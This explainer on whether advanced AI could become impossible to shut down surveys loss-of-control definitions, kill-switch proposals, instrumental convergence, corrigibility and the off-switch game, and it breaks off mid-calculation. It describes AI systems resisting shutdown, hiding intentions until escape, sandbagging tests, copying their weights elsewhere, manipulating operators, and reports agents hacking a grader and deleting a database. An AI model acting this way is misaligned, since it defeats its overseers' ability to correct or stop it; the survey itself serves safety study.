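# Whether advanced AI could become impossible to turn off, and how the risk of disaster is estimated

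## What it means to turn an AI off

In the debate over AI risk, shutdown means stopping an AI system from running and acting, by any means from ending a program to destroying every copy. Most software is easy to shut down. AI systems run on computers, which need electricity, and somebody owns both. But some researchers argue that a sufficiently advanced AI could become impossible to stop, and they consider this one of the main ways AI could lead to disaster. Whether they are right depends partly on how AI systems work and partly on what "off" means.

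The worry is about as old as the electronic computer. In a 1951 BBC talk, Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, asked where people would stand if machines became more intelligent than them. He mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments to keep the machines subservient. In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), wrote that if people cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

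### How a large model runs

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each of the model's many small computing units affects the next. During training, a program runs enormous amounts of text, images and other data through the model and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The resulting file is much easier to move, since a trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help.

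To run an AI model, an operator loads its weights into the memory of a group of chips and sends in text. The chips compute which fragment of text should come next, add it to the end, and repeat until the answer is complete. Work on that request then stops, and the weights remain unchanged. When a chat seems to continue, the software around the model has usually sent the earlier conversation back in with the new message.

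A company with many customers loads the same model weights onto many machines, often in several data centres, and each copy serves many people at once. The user's own device does little more than display the result. Turning off a phone therefore does not turn off the AI, according to *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website. The site accompanies a book that warns against building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks). The companies decide whether to shut the AI down, and the page adds that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams.

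An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps, such as running programs or using websites. Its makers connect a model to software that gives it tools, including a web browser, a command line, files that serve as its memory, and often accounts and passwords. The software carries out each command the model produces and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. This loop sometimes runs for days. Turning off the chips that run the model does not undo what the agent has already done. It may have written notes that a new copy could use to continue the work, started programs on other machines, rented a server or placed orders.

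### Grades of "off"

"Turning off an AI" can thus refer to at least five acts, which ask for very different powers.

| Act | Who can do it | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| End one process | Whoever operates the machine, in seconds | All other copies of the model, and anything the agent started elsewhere |
| Cut one user's access | The company that provides the model | Service to everyone else, and that user's access to rival models |
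| Withdraw the model from service | The company, with any cloud firms that also sell access | The weights in storage, ready to load again |
| Delete the developer's weights | The developer, if it can find all its backups | Any copies that other people have obtained or stolen |
| Eliminate every copy | Nobody alone, once copies have left the developer's hands | The knowledge of how to train another model like it |

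A company can withdraw a model on mere suspicion because it can restore the model the next day. Deleting the weights destroys an asset that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so a company would probably want much better evidence first. Eliminating every copy is mainly a matter of finding them all, and the effort fails if searchers miss one. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so searchers would not have a complete list of places to look.

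In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), which carries an interview by the news agency AFP, Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, explains that a "kill switch" for an agent is the ability to interrupt what it is doing. The organisation that deployed the agent has that ability because it can cut off the computing power the agent runs on. In this sense, an agent is as easy to stop as any other program. Papernot also considers a case in which somebody has used AI to spread a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. No single command can stop the worm. Defenders would have to interrupt all the copies simultaneously, device by device, because a cleaned machine can catch the worm again from one they missed, and no company or government has access to all the devices.

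The AI would still be "on" at that stage if the worm carried the weights of a small model and ran them on the machines it infected. The worm would then be the AI, and nobody could switch it off with one command. If the worm carried only ordinary malicious code, the AI would be off, but the worm could keep doing harm.

Other specialists AFP consulted make a similar distinction. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, thinks an emergency shutdown is possible in theory and in practice when an operator fully controls a centralised system, but much harder when AI programs have permission to act on other software, files and machines. Thierry Poibeau of the French research centre CNRS calls the image of a single button for "AI" misleading, because no one person controls all the companies and services involved. This point applies to AI as a whole, and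 people may still be able to shut down a particular system when they control the machines and services it depends on.

### Loss of control and its degrees

Shutdown is one part of the larger subject of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and control is hard or impossible to regain. A system acting in this way is called a rogue AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control similarly, and requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Its definition covers scenarios with one system or many, and both accidents and deliberate acts, including a human decision to release a highly autonomous system.

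Official definitions of loss of control vary in strictness. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, compared a number of them. The definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, this covers a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought goods for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. People regained control at once in both cases, so a definition that requires "no clear path" to regaining control excludes them.

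To sort such cases, Stix and colleagues use two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt, and it has two components: the difficulty of keeping the AI from doing further harm, and the difficulty of halting the harmful process it has already set going. A working off switch deals with the first component and may do nothing about the second. From the two scales they derive three degrees:

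- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain, such as the deleted database.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario from the literature, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems while hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People finally pull the systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow.
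- Strict loss of control covers events of the greatest severity that nobody can ever reverse, above all human extinction.

Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees. They based this division on a review of 130 works, in which they found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, which they placed on a logarithmic scale from 0 ($1) to 100 ($550 trillion). The upper limit of Deviation is about $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale. It comes from a threshold that the US government used in 2011 to identify cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. All 12 scenarios were above this limit, with eight classed as bounded and four as strict.

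The exercise is more useful for its vocabulary than for its measurements. Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same sum of money for both scales, and their graph cannot show an event that is devastating but quickly stopped, or mild but permanent. They concede that extinction is unusually easy to put a monetary value on, which may have helped those four scenarios pass the test of concreteness. They present the boundaries as aids to intuition, and these objections do not undermine the distinction they most want policymakers to keep, between disasters that end and disasters that do not.

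People can also lose control of an AI that they are still able to turn off. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system circumvents or opposes human oversight, from passive loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to AI because competitors do so or because they trust the results, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The off switch may still work, but people can no longer judge when to use it.

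Uuk and colleagues also distinguish control from alignment. They call a system aligned if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend, and such a system would remain controllable. But a system with the wrong objectives might still be under control if the safety measures around it were good enough. A reliable means of shutdown is one such measure, and it is useful when alignment has failed.

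*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most writing on the subject for never saying what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It concludes that control comes in levels, so people can lose it over one matter and keep it over more important ones, and that control always belongs to someone. A company may be able to withdraw a model while the residents of a city whose services run on it have no say. On this view, people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, as they would with a computer worm that merely spreads. The definition is so broad that it covers many problems unrelated to dangerous machines, but it requires anyone who says "we can turn it off" to specify who "we" are.

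### What makes any system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He answered with a list of properties that make any kind of system hard to stop, not only computers.

Speed is the simplest reason a process can be impossible to stop. A flash flood may arrive before anyone can respond, even where the means of diverting the water exist. A process can also be impossible to stop because nobody notices it in time. In a coup by trusted officers, the government may have had the power to stop them but seen no reason to use it. Sourbut treats speed and difficulty of detection as two sides of one problem, because early warning and quick reactions can each make up for a lack of the other.

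A robust system takes a lot of work to unplug because it has no single point of failure, just as a decentralised insurgency survives the capture of any one cell. Dependence makes unplugging harmful to those who rely on the system. Governments rescue large banks because their collapse would bring down too many others, and those who would lose most have a reason to oppose the closure. RTL Today reports that Papernot expects the same of AI. He thinks that as institutions rely more on computing power, it will become harder to use as a kill switch, since cutting it would also halt legitimate work.

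Defence is the capacity to hit back or deter. An army is the obvious example, but Sourbut also counts lawyers, public relations and protective norms. Finally, expansion tends to produce several of the other properties. An invasive weed, for example, is hard to notice while it is rare, spreads fast once established, and by then grows in too many places for anyone to pull up. Anything that copies itself and doubles in number each day goes from one copy to about a thousand in ten days and about a million in twenty.

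These properties come in degrees, and enough of any one can make a system impossible to turn off. The system also does not need to want to survive. A flood is hard to stop even though it has no desires, and a bank that is too big to fail is protected because other people have an interest in keeping it open. Even defence does not require a motive in the system itself, because its owners and customers can defend it. Some of these properties are already goals of ordinary engineering. Software engineers build services that keep running when some of the machines lose power, and a developer that competes for customers has a strong incentive to make its product indispensable.

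Developers have less to gain from a system that hides its power, defends itself or spreads on its own. But a capable agent might have its own reasons to acquire those properties, according to the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as staying in operation. Judging whether an advanced AI could be turned off therefore involves three separate questions. These are whether it would resist being shut down, whether it could survive a determined attempt to stop it, whether or not it resists, and whether the people able to stop it would notice the danger in time and decide to act.

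## Three views on whether advanced AI could be stopped

People who have studied the question give three main answers. Some think that nobody could stop a sufficiently capable AI, because it would foresee the attempt. Others expect people to keep the power to stop it, because AI depends on hardware, electricity and institutions that people run. A third group thinks the outcome depends on whether developers and governments prepare ways to stop it beforehand. All three groups accept that a company can turn off an ordinary chatbot today, but they disagree about whether this is evidence that people could stop much more capable systems.

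### The case that nobody could stop it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the book behind the If Anyone Builds It website, hold this view in its plainest form. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Roman Yampolskiy have each supplied parts of the argument, though they do not all draw the same conclusion from it. In order, the steps are:

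1. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay in operation, because an AI that is off cannot pursue the goal.
2. A sufficiently capable AI would know that people can turn it off, and would foresee how they might try.
3. It would therefore hide its abilities and intentions until an attempt to stop it was bound to fail.
4. Meanwhile, the company running it would have strong financial reasons to leave it on and to explain away any warning signs.
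5. When it was ready, the AI could put copies of itself on computers outside its developer's reach, and persuade or pay people to act for it.
6. People would discover the danger only after their means of stopping it had ceased to work.

*Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, retells Russell's thought experiment about why an AI might resist being turned off. Someone tells a robot to fetch a cup of coffee, and the robot disables its off switch because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This is a simple case of instrumental convergence, and it doesn't require the robot to be conscious or fear death. Researchers have also proved theorems that support parts of the argument under particular assumptions. Russell does not conclude that every AI must resist,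 and he has long argued for machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to let people correct them.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, because cooperation earns it trust and freedom, and turns on people once they can no longer stop it. If he is right, good behaviour in testing proves little, because a safe AI and a patient, dangerous one would behave alike. More testing would not help as long as the AI could tell a test from real use. Hastings-Woodhouse adds the problem of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Its developers could then underestimate its abilities as well as misjudge its goals.

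Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI company might not notice when its model became capable of escaping, and that by the time staff saw an attempt, the AI could have code running elsewhere. It might be running in a rogue state's data centre, or have worked out how to run much smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that when companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, they dismissed each incident on the grounds that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived to matter. As long as companies react this way, only the limits of the AI's own abilities prevent an escape.

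Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, sees the people who control the off switch as a weakness. When an interviewer for the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked him in 2023 about simply turning off malevolent systems, he answered that they would be able to manipulate people. An AI with that skill could talk its operators into leaving it on, without having to break through any barrier. In 2024, OpenAI was tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability on a four-level scale. The top level was for a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interest. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's o1 was the first model to reach the second level.

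None of this applies to an AI of modest ability, so supporters of the argument also need a reason to expect very capable AI. Many point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, expects such a loop to begin within two to ten years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the loop would end with models so capable that present calculations about what AI cannot do would no longer matter.

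Supporters do not claim to know which route an AI would take. Yudkowsky has often used the comparison of a beginner playing a chess grandmaster, who can predict defeat without predicting a single move. The argument depends on relative ability, so it would fail if the AI were not clearly better than its opponents at planning, hacking or persuasion. It would also fail if the AI started from a position too weak for skill to save it, as a grandmaster with only a king and a few pawns may lose to a beginner.

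### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, makes the stronger claim that controlling a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The writer Tamlyn Hunt summarises his 2022 paper in the Scientific American article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. In Hunt's summary, Yampolskiy argues that people cannot understand or predict even present AI systems, which fall far short of superintelligence, and that the problem will get worse as AI becomes more capable. He concludes that any method of control will offer only probabilities, not proof. Hunt argues that probabilities are not enough, because a superintelligence would exploit any gap, however small.

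Hunt put this demand for near-perfect solutions to Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI. Leike replied that nothing in the real world is perfect, that a method is either good enough or not, and that how good it must be depends on how the technology develops. Yampolskiy does not go as far as Hunt, who concludes that safety research merely enables reckless development. He told Hunt that such research might raise the chance of an aligned and controllable AI from 1 per cent to perhaps 2, and that this may be better than nothing.

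Leike's reply is logically sound. Neither the lack of a guarantee nor unpredictability shows that control will fail. The operator of a chess program cannot predict its moves but can still close the program. To get from "no guarantee" to "certain failure", Hunt has to assume that the AI will look for gaps and get through one before anybody reacts, which relies again on the earlier premises about hiding and escape. But if Yampolskiy is right about the limits of understanding, nobody should expect a proof of safety before somebody builds a superintelligence. Anyone who requires proof therefore has a reason to oppose building one, and Hunt does call for a worldwide pause.

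### The case that people will keep the power to stop it

In its simplest form, this view rests on plugs and cables. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the fullest version of the view, and they put more weight on institutions than on plugs. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, and they regard it as a tool that people can and should control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Applied to shutdown, their reasoning runs:

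1. Capability is different from power. What an AI can do in the world depends on money, machines, access and permission, and people decide whether it gets them.
2. AI enters important work slowly, because somebody has to build a product for each use and organisations have to change before they can use it. People therefore find many faults while the stakes are still low.
3. Organisations give a system serious responsibilities only after it has done well with smaller ones, and they drop it if it misbehaves.
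4. Engineers know many ways to control a system without relying on its good intentions.
5. Defenders have AI too, and they can look inside the system that worries them.
6. If a system gets loose anyway, hardened infrastructure and good cybersecurity limit the damage.
7. People can therefore keep the power to stop AI as it becomes more capable, provided they keep adapting.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends mostly on the distinction between capability and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They see two steps to disaster: an AI gains power as it becomes more capable, and with enough power it escapes control. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they want to keep even a highly capable AI from gaining that power. People who fear superintelligence, they write, see little hope of doing this and so concentrate on giving the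 AI good aims.

They also doubt that the AI would be the better player, since its opponents would be people using AI. Human biology has hardly changed since prehistory, but tools have made humans far more powerful. Speed gives machines a decisive advantage at chess, but it matters much less in most areas of life. Where it does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic controls and people stay in charge overall. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. The second prediction directly contradicts Hinton's fear. They think existing experiments do little to settle the question of persuasion, because the subjects had little to lose. In one study, some subjects only had to say whether they believed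 a claim, and others had to give a £20 bonus to charity.

On this view, slow adoption gives people repeated chances to intervene. If a robot sent to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody put a similar system in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pressure towards safety in self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and came out ahead of Cruise, which was more aggressive and lost its licence. They acknowledge that social media fits their argument less well. Harm was hard to trace to a particular product, so the market did not punish unsafe design and regulators were slow to act. They expect some future uses of AI to be more like social media than like cars.

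"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes many forms of control between trusting a model's own judgement and having a person approve every action. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it crosses a set threshold. A fail-safe puts it into a safe state when it malfunctions. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs for its task. Developers can also have simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. None of these methods requires the controlled system to have good aims. A later guide to the essay's thesis, in the newsletter of the same name, says that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

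Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem too, although an important one. Advances in AI help models deceive, but they also help defenders detect deception, and defenders can examine a model's internals. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about self-improvement than the *AI 2027* group does. Many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, such as the time organisations take to change, and an AI cannot remove those by improving its own design.

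### The "missing quadrant" and what its authors concede

Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when the three announced a new research organisation, STABL. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions on a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Some people expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck. Kapoor and colleagues call this technological determinism and attribute it to many chief executives of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics. At the opposite corner of the chart, people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and insist that technology fit them.

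The "missing" quadrant belongs to people who take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously, and Kapoor and colleagues think there are too few of them. People in this quadrant believe the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capability. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so they want to ask how trials could become faster.

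Their article sets out four theses, and none of them mentions shutdown. The connection is that the same bottlenecks should also slow an AI's accumulation of power, which would leave people more time to step in. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede a good deal, both in this article and in earlier work:

- They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. This matters for shutdown if those models include open-weight ones.
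- They take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In the first results, AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.
- They agree that alignment is unsolved. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and the *AI 2027* authors expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. Both sides want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned, and neither would let current AI run data centres or nuclear weapons on its own.
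- They accept that their view would have failed if somebody developed and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade. The joint statement uses that term for systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper, and that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans.
- They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They would then probably be wrong wholesale, not slightly.
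- They leave military AI out of their analysis. They also allow that a very large company could do catastrophic damage with badly controlled AI before the market punished it.
- They recommend, cautiously, some policies that could backfire. Releasing open models spreads power and helps defenders, but it might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

Kapoor and colleagues also call resilience, society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks, and they say that institutions need serious reform. This is perhaps their most important concession on the question of shutdown. They are claiming that people can keep control if they build defences they have so far neglected, which is weaker than claiming that people will keep it. Kapoor and Narayanan seem comfortable with this, since they describe their thesis as a prescription as much as a prediction.

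Events in the summer of 2026 cast some doubt on that confidence. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. AI safety researchers largely saw such incidents as a crisis for alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan present their own view as a middle ground between those researchers and cybersecurity specialists.

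### The case that it depends on preparation

In September 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested making kill switches mandatory for AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for slower AI progress, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman had backed him. Members of Congress had already introduced a bill on kill switches that summer. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, asked several specialists what such a device would do, among them Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Their answers, with Clark's proposal, suggest the following argument:

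1. Whoever controls the machines an AI runs on can stop it there, often easily.
2. Stopping an AI that had spread around the world would be close to impossible.
3. Whether an AI stays within reach therefore depends heavily on arrangements that people make before anything goes wrong, such as where it runs, what it may connect to and who is watching it.
4. A switch is useless unless somebody has the authority to use it and knows when to do so.
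5. Companies have weak incentives to prepare all this, and weaker ones to use it.
6. The outcome is therefore not fixed, and depends on whether developers and governments prepare.

Vermeer says a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial" because one can unplug a cable, and he thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents so far. An AI also needs the physical world for many things. If defenders know where a system is running, they could isolate it with existing tools from cryptography and cybersecurity. But he says doing any of this on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do". For the worst cases, he has studied "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue system, an idea that Hall calls far more speculative. So Vermeer largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about an AI that is still in its data centre, and comes close to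 Yudkowsky and Soares about one that has spread widely.

Nitzberg contrasts AI with a factory, where one big switch stops all the machines. He sees an equivalent for AI as still more of an aspiration than a reality, but engineers could build one into the chips. Each data-centre chip would need a regular message from the authorities, perhaps every minute, and would stop working if the message didn't arrive. The AI would therefore stop unless people kept letting it run, whereas an ordinary kill switch fails if people hesitate or something blocks their command. The scheme could cover only chips that contained the mechanism, which is one reason somebody would have to install it well before an emergency.

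Other specialists put more emphasis on organisation than on hardware. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks of a kill switch as a set of measures to stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. They work only if a company has decided in advance how it will respond, and companies without the right policies, he says, "have no prayer". By the same reasoning, a company would do well to practise its response, since an untested plan may fail. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, like Poibeau, rejects the idea of a single switch. Kahana and Baker both want better monitoring to catch incidents early.

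Verma (2026) also focuses on monitoring in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the incidents of summer 2026, but Verma argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities, and that people cannot contain or control what they cannot detect.

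Even with good monitoring, somebody would have to decide when to act, and Nitzberg points out that the decision might come before they had all the information. Vermeer doubts that companies would use an off switch even where one is trivial to build, because shutting down a system would disrupt their operations and weaken their competitive position. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly complain that companies explain away warning signs. But people can change incentives, and a proposal for mandatory switches would make little sense otherwise.

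### Where the views part

A simple formula makes the disagreement easier to state. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a capability–control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences. C_control(t) stands for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula cannot give a number. They also warn that a growing gap is not necessarily unsafe, because safeguards may have started with plenty of margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

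In these terms, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that C_AI will reach a level that no achievable control can match. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to improve along with capability, partly because people will use AI to control AI. Vermeer and Nitzberg think that how much C_control grows depends largely on what people choose, and that companies left to themselves may choose too little of it.

The formula leaves out who has control and whose interests they serve. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that institutions will keep serving people, and they predict that more and more human jobs will consist of controlling AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) questions this assumption, arguing that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. If AI replaces human workers and decision-makers, institutions will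 lose much of their reason to look after people. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for example, would depend far less on its citizens. In this passive loss of control, the off switch would still work, but the people in charge of it would have little reason to use it for the public's benefit.

Proponents of each view should also be able to say what evidence would count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor have done so most clearly, with their predictions about forecasting and persuasion and their statement about strong AGI. The view that nobody could stop a capable AI is harder to test. On this view, the AI would behave well for a period before the disaster, so good behaviour is only weak evidence against it. Better evidence would come from methods that reliably exposed hidden plans, even in models with a strong motive and a real opportunity to conceal them. The case for preparation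 would be weaker if even the best-prepared organisations failed to stop an AI, or if unprepared ones always succeeded.

| Point of disagreement | Nobody could stop it | People keep the power | It depends on preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does greater capability bring power? | Yes, by hacking, copying and persuasion | Not unless people grant access and resources | It depends on the limits people set beforehand |
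| Could an AI hide its intentions until too late? | Yes, and it would have reason to | Defenders can find deception, with AI's help | Yes, if monitoring lags behind capability |
| Would there be time to react? | No, the decisive steps would come before anyone noticed | Yes, because adoption takes decades | Only if people have decided in advance what to do |
| Would companies use the switch? | No, they would protect revenue and dismiss warnings | Usually, because poorly controlled AI is bad business | Not reliably, unless incentives change |
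| What would count against the view? | People keep exposing and stopping highly capable AI that has a real chance to escape | Strong AGI arrives within a decade, or AI far outdoes trained people at persuasion | Preparation makes no difference in realistic trials |

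## Whether an advanced AI would resist shutdown: the arguments

Shutdown resistance is behaviour by an AI system that prevents or delays its shutdown. To resist, a system needs a motive and the means, such as access to its own servers or to the staff who run them. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that keeping the means from agents would be difficult and have significant drawbacks, because people gain a lot by giving them an understanding of the world and tools such as web browsers. Much of the theory therefore concerns motive, including whether a capable AI would have a reason to stop people from turning it off and whether developers could train one without such a reason.

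In much of this work, an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it reliably picks the first when it could have either. A chess program prefers winning in this sense, whatever goes on inside it.

### Instrumental convergence

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation would be a subgoal of most goals that people might give a machine. Russell's coffee-fetching robot illustrates the same idea. In 2012, Bostrom stated the general thesis of instrumental convergence. He argued that certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

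The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), where he distinguishes what would help an agent reach a goal from what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI may also have several goals, some of which may count against resisting shutdown. Thorstad adds that a general tendency to seek power does not by itself threaten humanity, because the degree matters. Most people pursue some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

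Thorstad applies the point to shutdown in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). The risk of catastrophe depends on whether an AI would resist shutdown when its own actions were about to cause a catastrophe. That outcome would defeat many goals, including any that involve people's welfare or wishes. To conclude from instrumental convergence that the AI would still resist, one must add a premise that Bostrom's thesis doesn't contain: either the AI gives no weight to people's welfare or wishes, or something else outweighs them.

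Defenders try to supply the missing premise by arguing that training often teaches AI systems the wrong goals. Designers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, and an agent can score well on it without doing what they want. One agent, rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. In other cases, an agent learns a goal that fits the designers' wishes only in the training environment. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but once keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

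Thorstad accepts these examples but points out that many involve very simple systems, and that language models understand morality much better. He tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a scenario Russell had used to illustrate a badly specified goal. He asked it to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model answered that it would not, and gave the right moral reasons.

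*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) probably gives the best reply, which resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn. The paper argues that an AI with misaligned goals would behave as people prefer only as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise it for doing otherwise. The model's good answer to Thorstad is therefore weak evidence about its goals.

The bank robbery comparison also overstates how extreme resistance has to be. Staying switched on for another hour is a much smaller step, and an AI could take it without judging it harmful. People will want to shut a system down when they suspect its plan is dangerous, but the system may have judged that plan safe. Thorstad is right that instrumental convergence alone does not predict catastrophic resistance, but even an AI that cared about avoiding catastrophe would resist if it wrongly judged its plan safe and was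 strongly enough attached to its task.

### Corrigibility

In 2015, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong turned the worry into a design problem. They called an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it, and they set four requirements:

- It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
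- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

This requires much more than obedience. An AI that always stopped on command would still fail if it had talked its operators out of giving the command or built a successor that ignored them.

An AI could be rewarded for shutting down, but if the reward is too large, it will shut itself down at once and do no work. Armstrong proposed utility indifference, in which an AI that shuts down receives exactly what it would have expected to gain by continuing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a simple version of this is fragile. Since the AI gains and loses nothing by shutting down, any trivial advantage can change its choice. For example, if it found another use for the shutdown button's resources,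 it would avoid situations in which people could press the button.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves more generally that maximising a single reward cannot guarantee corrigibility. The proof covers environments in which the agent can tamper with its own reward, and in which some states that people regard as catastrophic still earn it reward. No single reward function meets all the criteria for corrigibility across this whole class of environments, though this doesn't mean that every such agent will resist shutdown.

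### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, dropped the assumption that the AI knows its goal. In the paper's model, a robot tries to maximise value for a human but is unsure what the human values. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

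Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

A human who judges perfectly will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone. The extra 4 is the value of the information in the human's decision.

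Now suppose the human errs with probability *e*, stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth

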